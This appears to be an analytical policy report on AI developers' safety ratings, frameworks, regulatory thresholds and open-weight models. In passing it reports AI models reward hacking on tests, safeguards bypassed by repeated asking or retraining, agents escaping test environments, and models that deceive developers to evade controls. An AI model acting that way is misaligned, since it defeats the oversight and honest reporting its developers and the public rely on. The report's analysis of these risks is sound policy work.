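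We have no comparison group that would isolate the effect of the law. The closest comparison is between Meta and xAI, two American companies that came under the same California law in January and moved in opposite directions. This suggests that factors inside the companies mattered more than the law, though two companies are weak evidence.

The average score could also rise in a future edition without any company improving. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. If DeepSeek now drops out and the other companies' scores stay the same, the average will rise from 1.27 to 1.38.

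### Do other ratings agree?

Other ratings also place xAI near the bottom but differ on other developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, scores how much developers publish about their models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), xAI got 14 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition, the joint lowest score, and DeepSeek also did badly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the middle, far behind IBM's 95.

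The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the assessment changed. The researchers added new criteria that made the test harder, and they assessed xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, whose lower scores reduced the average. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than others, perhaps because companies that are already open are more willing to sign.

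Both of those ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the tracker Gray Swan launched in late 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of cases, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9%.

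Google's results match its third place in the index less closely. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%, worse than Grok's, but its Gemini 4 Argon did best on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. A single grade for a company can therefore hide a weak model.

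### More documents

Developers have responded to the law most clearly by publishing fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all did so as American and European deadlines approached.

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write frameworks. None of the laws existed then, so the deadlines do not explain why these companies had frameworks. Twelve developers had written one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

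| Date | What developers published | What the rules required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Meta's first framework; xAI's draft, mostly placeholders | Nothing, but xAI's own deadline fell due |
| August 2025 | xAI's fuller framework | EU duties began |
| Around the end of 2025 | Anthropic's separate framework for California | California's law took effect on 1 January |
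| By June 2026 | Provisions in Meta's framework on losing control of a model | California's law covered this risk |

Meta's addition looks most like an effect of the law. In December 2025, METR listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as dangers covered by Meta's framework. Six months later, the index credited Meta with provisions on loss of control, which California's law lists as a catastrophic risk. The change of leadership could also explain the addition.

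However, none of the companies at the bottom that lacked a framework published one. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were missing from METR's list in December and still had no published framework in June, according to the index. The deadlines seem to have prompted developers with a framework to improve it, but not to have prompted those without one to publish their first.

### Did practice follow?

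A better safety framework doesn't necessarily change what a developer does. xAI said in its August 2025 framework that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A single score just under the limit can't show whether the result came from real improvement, training aimed at the test or luck.

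Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The developer can't have broken California's law with the coding model, because the law was not yet in force. Two disputes from February 2026 are more relevant to that law.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, and that OpenAI did not fully apply them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for that ability. Steven Adler and another outside commentator concluded that the wording was clear.

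Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model's risks again when an update materially improves the model. That month it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluation of the older model applied to the new version, and then said it had run additional checks. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects the new Deep Think had already been running on that model.

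California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so either company may have broken the law if Gallagher is right, but both claims are still only allegations. They concern the second- and third-highest-rated companies in the index, which doesn't mean that those companies behave worse than the ones below them. A watchdog can catch a developer breaking a promise only if the developer has made one, and Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework.

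Anthropic limited that exposure just before California's law took effect. It published a thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed commitments in a separate, voluntary policy. Gallagher objects that the legal framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law encourages thin frameworks like this one by fining developers that break their promises.

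The index also found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

### Mistral

Signing the Code seems to be a poor guide to a developer's rating. Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU and signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025), and its grade improved. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the rest "overreach", as TechInformed reported, and its grade fell.

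In Mistral's case, the likely explanation is that the EU's duties for models with systemic risks didn't apply to it. Writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of models with systemic risks. Mistral lists its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, only as a "General Purpose AI Model". Under that classification, Mistral had to document the model and its training for the EU, but didn't have to provide a risk assessment or safety framework.

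Mistral told the news agency AFP that it complies with the EU's rules, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. It can comply and still deserve its low grade, because its legal obligations are much less demanding than the index's criteria.

Mistral also replied that the index penalises open-weight models, and that companies that download such a model decide how to set it up and can build the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators; for example, a developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework or whistleblower policy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company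 never answered the survey.

Mistral may soon fall under the EU's safety duties. In October 2026 it launched Large 4, its biggest model so far. Mistral built it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, together they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about a month of training and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about ten months. Large 4 could therefore easily fall under the EU's duties while staying outside the American laws.

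If it does, Mistral will have to give the EU's AI Office the framework it promised when it signed the Code, though outsiders might not see the framework.

Before Mistral released the weights, cybersecurity companies, other partners and state bodies spent October attacking a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. Mistral put the weights online on 29 October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). So a developer with no published framework can still take precautions, but without one, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

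### Why leading developers weakened their promises to pause

The companies at the top have also lowered some of their standards. When METR reviewed the twelve frameworks in December 2025, eight set conditions for halting a model's development and nine for halting its release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set both kinds of condition. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

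Anthropic made the most prominent change. Under its original policy, the company would pause if a model reached a certain level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. The February 2026 version commits it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if competitors release risky models without similar safeguards.

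Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic who gave different reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had put enormous pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure.

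A minimum standard for all developers would address Kaplan's problem. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $100 million and prevents accidents the developer would pay $150 million to avoid. If the measure also delays a product and sends $300 million of profit to rivals, the developer will drop it. If every rival has to adopt the same measure, the developer won't lose that profit and will keep the measure. But the standard has to cover nearly every developer. If more than a sixth of the $300 million would still go to rivals outside the rule, the measure again costs the developer more than it is worth.

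Karnofsky's problem would remain even if the minimum standard covered every developer. A legal requirement to stop at a certain level of ability would give all of them a reason to report that they hadn't reached it. Banks short of capital faced the same temptation when regulators let them measure their own risk. A common standard therefore needs independent testing. Without it, developers may stop openly weakening their promises and report unreliable measurements instead.

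Nobody has tried such a floor. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise, but it requires no pause from anyone, so it did not protect Anthropic from its rivals. Developers can take some costly measures without a floor. In April 2026, two months after weakening its policy, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small number of organisations so that they could fix thousands of security flaws the model had found. But delaying a wider release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development, so this is only modest evidence that developers will restrain themselves.

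Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But they would stop only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has rejected even a slowdown. He called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

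American competition law is another obstacle to a private agreement. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The September accord says its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which may offer them some protection. A government requirement would avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the law.

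The case for a common minimum standard therefore seems strong for measures such as outside testing, which cost money and take a few weeks. It is much weaker for an open-ended pause, because the losses would be far larger and even a few rivals not covered by the standard could make a pause unattractive.

### Are the lowest-rated developers the most dangerous?

The hacking incidents that prompted the EU's information requests in August involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, three of the four highest-rated developers. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. Among the lowest-rated developers, the most serious documented harm was the abuse of Grok to make sexual images.

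Leading developers may cause more accidents because more people use their models. If one developer has 20 times as many users as another and a fifth of the accident rate per user, it will have four times as many accidents. Leading developers' models are also more capable. Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A model that can't do this is less dangerous in that respect, however careless its developer is.

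Outsiders also learn more about companies that test their models and publish the results. Some of the index's reviewers gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral credit for having no reported retaliation against whistleblowers, while others saw only a lack of information. The second reading seems safer, because a list of known incidents will understate the risk from developers that nobody is watching closely.

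The weaker developers are also catching up, at least in some areas. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives results from the testing company Artificial Analysis on three cybersecurity tests. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it.

| Model | CyberGym | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
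| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 74% | 68% | 27% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 58% | 27% |

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored near zero because they refused some of the tasks, not because they lacked the ability. Both beat Mistral's model on the other two tests. Mistral argues that its model's willingness is an advantage, because defenders often have to prove that a flaw exists before they can fix it, and attackers increasingly get around the leading models' refusals anyway. That argument is reasonable, but a model that helps every defender who asks will also help attackers, and they won't need to bypass any refusals.

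A minimum standard that raised Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI to Anthropic's level would leave much of today's risk in place, because companies at or near that level have also had serious incidents. Even Anthropic got only a D+ for its plans to control far more capable systems. To reduce that risk, the standard would have to require more than the best developers now do in some areas, and more from any developer whose models are highly capable. Raising the weakest developers will matter more as their models improve, particularly if they release the weights, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

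## Could AI development move out of a standard's reach?

A minimum standard can improve DeepSeek or Mistral only if it applies to them. A developer may fall outside a standard because it trains with too little computing power, earns too little revenue, or releases its models from another country. It can also withhold a product from a strict market, publish weights for others to modify, or keep a model for its own use. In banking and childcare, displacement usually meant that customers found another supplier, whereas an AI developer can be outside the rule from the start.

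### Below the thresholds

The American states set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's basic duties, such as documentation, start at 10²³ operations. Its safety duties start at 10²⁵, regardless of the developer's revenue.

Few developers say how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a count by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. Three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, were above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. About 15 more were between the EU's threshold and the American one, so the EU rule covered roughly six times as many models. Both counts are probably too low, because Epoch can't estimate a model whose developer reveals too little. None of the three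 models was Anthropic's, but the company still wrote a framework for California's law.

The table applies the thresholds to the five lowest-rated developers in the July safety index.

| Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations? (US states) | More than $500 million in revenue? (US states) | More than 10²⁵ operations? (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably, since Large 4 |
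| Alibaba | No public estimate above it in May | Yes, counting the whole group | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | No public estimate above it in May | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Z.ai | No public estimate above it in May | No, about $105 million in 2025 | Uncertain |

Only xAI clearly meets both American conditions. The figure for Z.ai's revenue comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

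Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, shows how a capable model can escape. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: six, the parameters that are active at any one time, and the tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 32 billion active parameters and its main training run used 15.5 trillion tokens:

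6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one. Later training adds to the total but would have to more than triple it to reach the EU's threshold. CAISI tested a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that it was the most capable model from any Chinese developer when it was released in November 2025, though it was behind the leading American models.

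Its successor, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as it used for K2, the training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and 4% more text would have put K3 over the EU's threshold. Reaching the American threshold would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 used. So K3 could easily fall under the EU's safety duties but outside the American laws. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems.

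Chinese developers have trouble getting advanced chips, which is reason enough to train efficiently. The evidence here doesn't show that Moonshot kept its models small to avoid regulation, the way some pig farms apparently stayed small. If the chip shortage is the reason, American export controls may be helping to keep Chinese models below the threshold that American states use to decide which models need oversight.

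Lawmakers have tried to cover cheaper models but have mostly given up. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models "distilled" from larger ones, meaning trained on their outputs, if the computing power for them cost at least $5 million, but the final version dropped this. California considered letting its Attorney General propose adding smaller developers, which would have required a new law, but abandoned the idea. CSIS describes a pending Michigan bill that would cover a model costing more than $5 million if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in a year. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

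The EU's rules are also likely to cover more models if the threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Some experts also think the current threshold is outdated. But raising it to the American level would probably exempt Mistral from the safety duties just as its Large 4 model makes the company subject to them.

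### A few months behind

The state laws make no exception for foreign companies, but an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or property in the United States. The EU can order a model off its market, but this would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

How much this matters depends on how good the uncovered models are. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of how far they trail the best closed models cover much of both problems. The main estimates come from CAISI, Epoch AI's findings page *Open-weight models*, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

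| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

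The choice of test probably explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. CAISI's longer estimate used two tests that developers could not have trained on. Private tests may overstate the gap if the testers run open models through hosting companies that serve a slightly worse version.

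It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, which meant the gap had narrowed on its tests. In early October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on a test called LiveBench, though a small difference in scores can represent months of work. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. It reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 points on a different index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's.

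Suppose downloadable models lag six months behind the most capable ones, and a national standard makes developers put strong safeguards on any model that can find and exploit software flaws. Six months after the first such model, anyone can download an equally capable one and remove its safeguards. The standard would keep the ability from attackers for only six months, though that delay could be very useful if defenders use it to fix flaws.

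The lag also limits how long a standard can delay a model before customers can get an equally good one elsewhere. With a six-month lag, a covered model that needs two months of required safety work still comes out four months ahead of its uncovered rivals, but if the work takes eight months, an uncovered rival releases an equally good model two months before it. This is another reason a few weeks of outside testing is easier to require than an open-ended pause.

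Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly argued that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, yet people still describe China as catching up or even winning. I find this objection persuasive as a criticism of the politics, but a standard that delays development by longer than the lead would still eliminate that lead.

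Some customers are already moving to Chinese models, though probably not because of safety rules. Chinese models are catching up with American ones in user numbers, according to The Business Times. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business. Chinese models can also be cheaper. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Researchers would need to study a sudden restriction on one supplier to isolate the effect of regulation. They could use Anthropic's 18-day suspension of Fable 5 if the companies that resell access to many models released their usage records.

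### Weights that other people change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round the refusals by asking a few more times.

Other companies already modify these models on a large scale. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Applied Compute, that lets customers retrain all of Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion parameters. The business is legitimate, and most customers presumably want a better coding assistant, but someone who wants a model that never refuses has the same freedom to retrain it.

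Legal responsibility for a modified model is hard to assign. The European Commission's guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is over 3 × 10²⁴, more than Moonshot used to train K2 from scratch. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person who made the model dangerous may have no duties under the EU AI Act, and the original developer may have complied with it fully. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have made developers responsible for controlling modified copies, but none of its successors does so.

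The White House's voluntary review of new models has not covered open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The gap may soon matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model privately and adapt it to their own systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A standard that stopped all open releases would take away that benefit, so the case for stopping releases is much stronger for models with dangerous abilities than for open-weight models in general.

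### Products kept out of Europe

A developer can avoid a market's strict standard by not selling there. Technology companies have done this in Europe several times, usually for a few months.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after about 180 other countries got it | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
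| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | Privacy: a dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after the American launch of October 2024 | Competition: Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Licences from September 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | Mainly privacy, along with what Meta called unpredictable regulation |
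| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, nearly three months after the American launch | OpenAI did not name a specific law |

None of these companies named the AI Act's duties on severe risks as its reason, and those duties began only in August 2025, after every decision in the table. Companies can prepare for a law before it takes effect, so the timing does not rule out some influence. But these cases, which people often cite in arguments about European AI regulation, are poor evidence that AI safety rules drive products away. They do show that leaving a market temporarily is practical, since a company can easily block a country's users or exclude them in a licence.

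Companies can also benefit from blaming regulation for a delay, because doing so puts pressure on lawmakers and hides problems such as a shortage of computing capacity. A better test would be to compare EU and British launch dates for models released since August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Britain is a useful comparison because it has similar privacy law but no equivalent of the AI Act.

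Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that it must still show by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements, and that it may receive more requests for information than companies that signed.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a powerful model without selling it, for example to write code or train the next model. The EU Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that the Act therefore generally doesn't apply to internal research models and tests before release, so it may not cover an accident during testing. The AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers.

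California covers internal use better than Europe does, through the quarterly risk summaries that large developers send the state. But the state can't check these summaries with its own tests, and the public doesn't see them. Large developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Five developers, including xAI, have agreed to let the government's CAISI test models before public release. But the agreements are voluntary, and nothing triggers a test if a developer never releases the model. Holding a model back is often the careful choice, as with Mythos, so a standard that applies only at release may not cover the models that developers judge too dangerous to release.

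### What could keep developers within reach

Big markets can export their rules, which is one reason for optimism. A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to operate differently there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. Safety frameworks fit the theory fairly well, since a developer can write one framework for all its models, and American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

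CSIS doubts that Europe was the cause. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came first and influenced both the American laws and the EU's negotiators. Many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies then worked on both the European and American rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* also argues for looking beyond whether Europe sets the rules or takes them. Whatever the cause, the companies that follow these common practices are mainly those that already had frameworks. The three Chinese developers in the safety index had neither published a framework nor signed the Code, although their models are available in Europe.

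Controlling access to chips looks more effective because a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones. The US has tightened its rules on renting computing capacity in Asia to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which makes the controls less effective over time. More importantly, the controls slow Chinese developers down without requiring them to become safer. A government could instead offer chips or cloud access to developers that met a safety standard. The nearest attempt was SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters check who was using them. No later state law has included this requirement.

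Customers could also demand safety, as large food buyers do through audits. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025, which shows that buyers can act without waiting for a law. But they were mainly concerned that data would reach China. A customer can prevent that by running the downloaded model on its own computers, which makes the model no safer against misuse. A bank has good reason to care whether its chatbot leaks customers' details, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using another copy of the model to attack a hospital.

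### The cost of sparing small firms

Critics object that minimum standards protect large companies by making it expensive for new ones to enter. Much of the cost is fixed. If a safety team, outside tests and an audit cost $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, 1% for one earning $500 million and 5% for one earning $100 million. The objection is stronger when the leading developers help write the rules, as Leland warned. Huijts thinks common safety standards can be compatible with EU competition law, provided they don't stop rivals from entering or growing.

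The usual reply is that the current laws spare small firms, which is largely true in the American states. A start-up that builds on someone else's model, or trains a modest one, has no obligations under the three state laws. These laws do not seem to keep many competitors out now.

But the exemption leaves out some of the developers that a minimum standard most needs to reach. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how much damage its model could do. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out. Its developer, Z.ai, earned about a fifth of California's $500 million revenue threshold, so it would not have to publish a safety framework even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

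A government could reduce this cost without making small firms pay for much more. CAISI and AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 themselves, so a developer need not pay to find out what its model can do. They don't need the developer's cooperation to test open weights. But a test may find a dangerous ability in weights that people have already downloaded. To prevent that, a standard would have to require testing before release, including for companies too small to be covered by today's laws.
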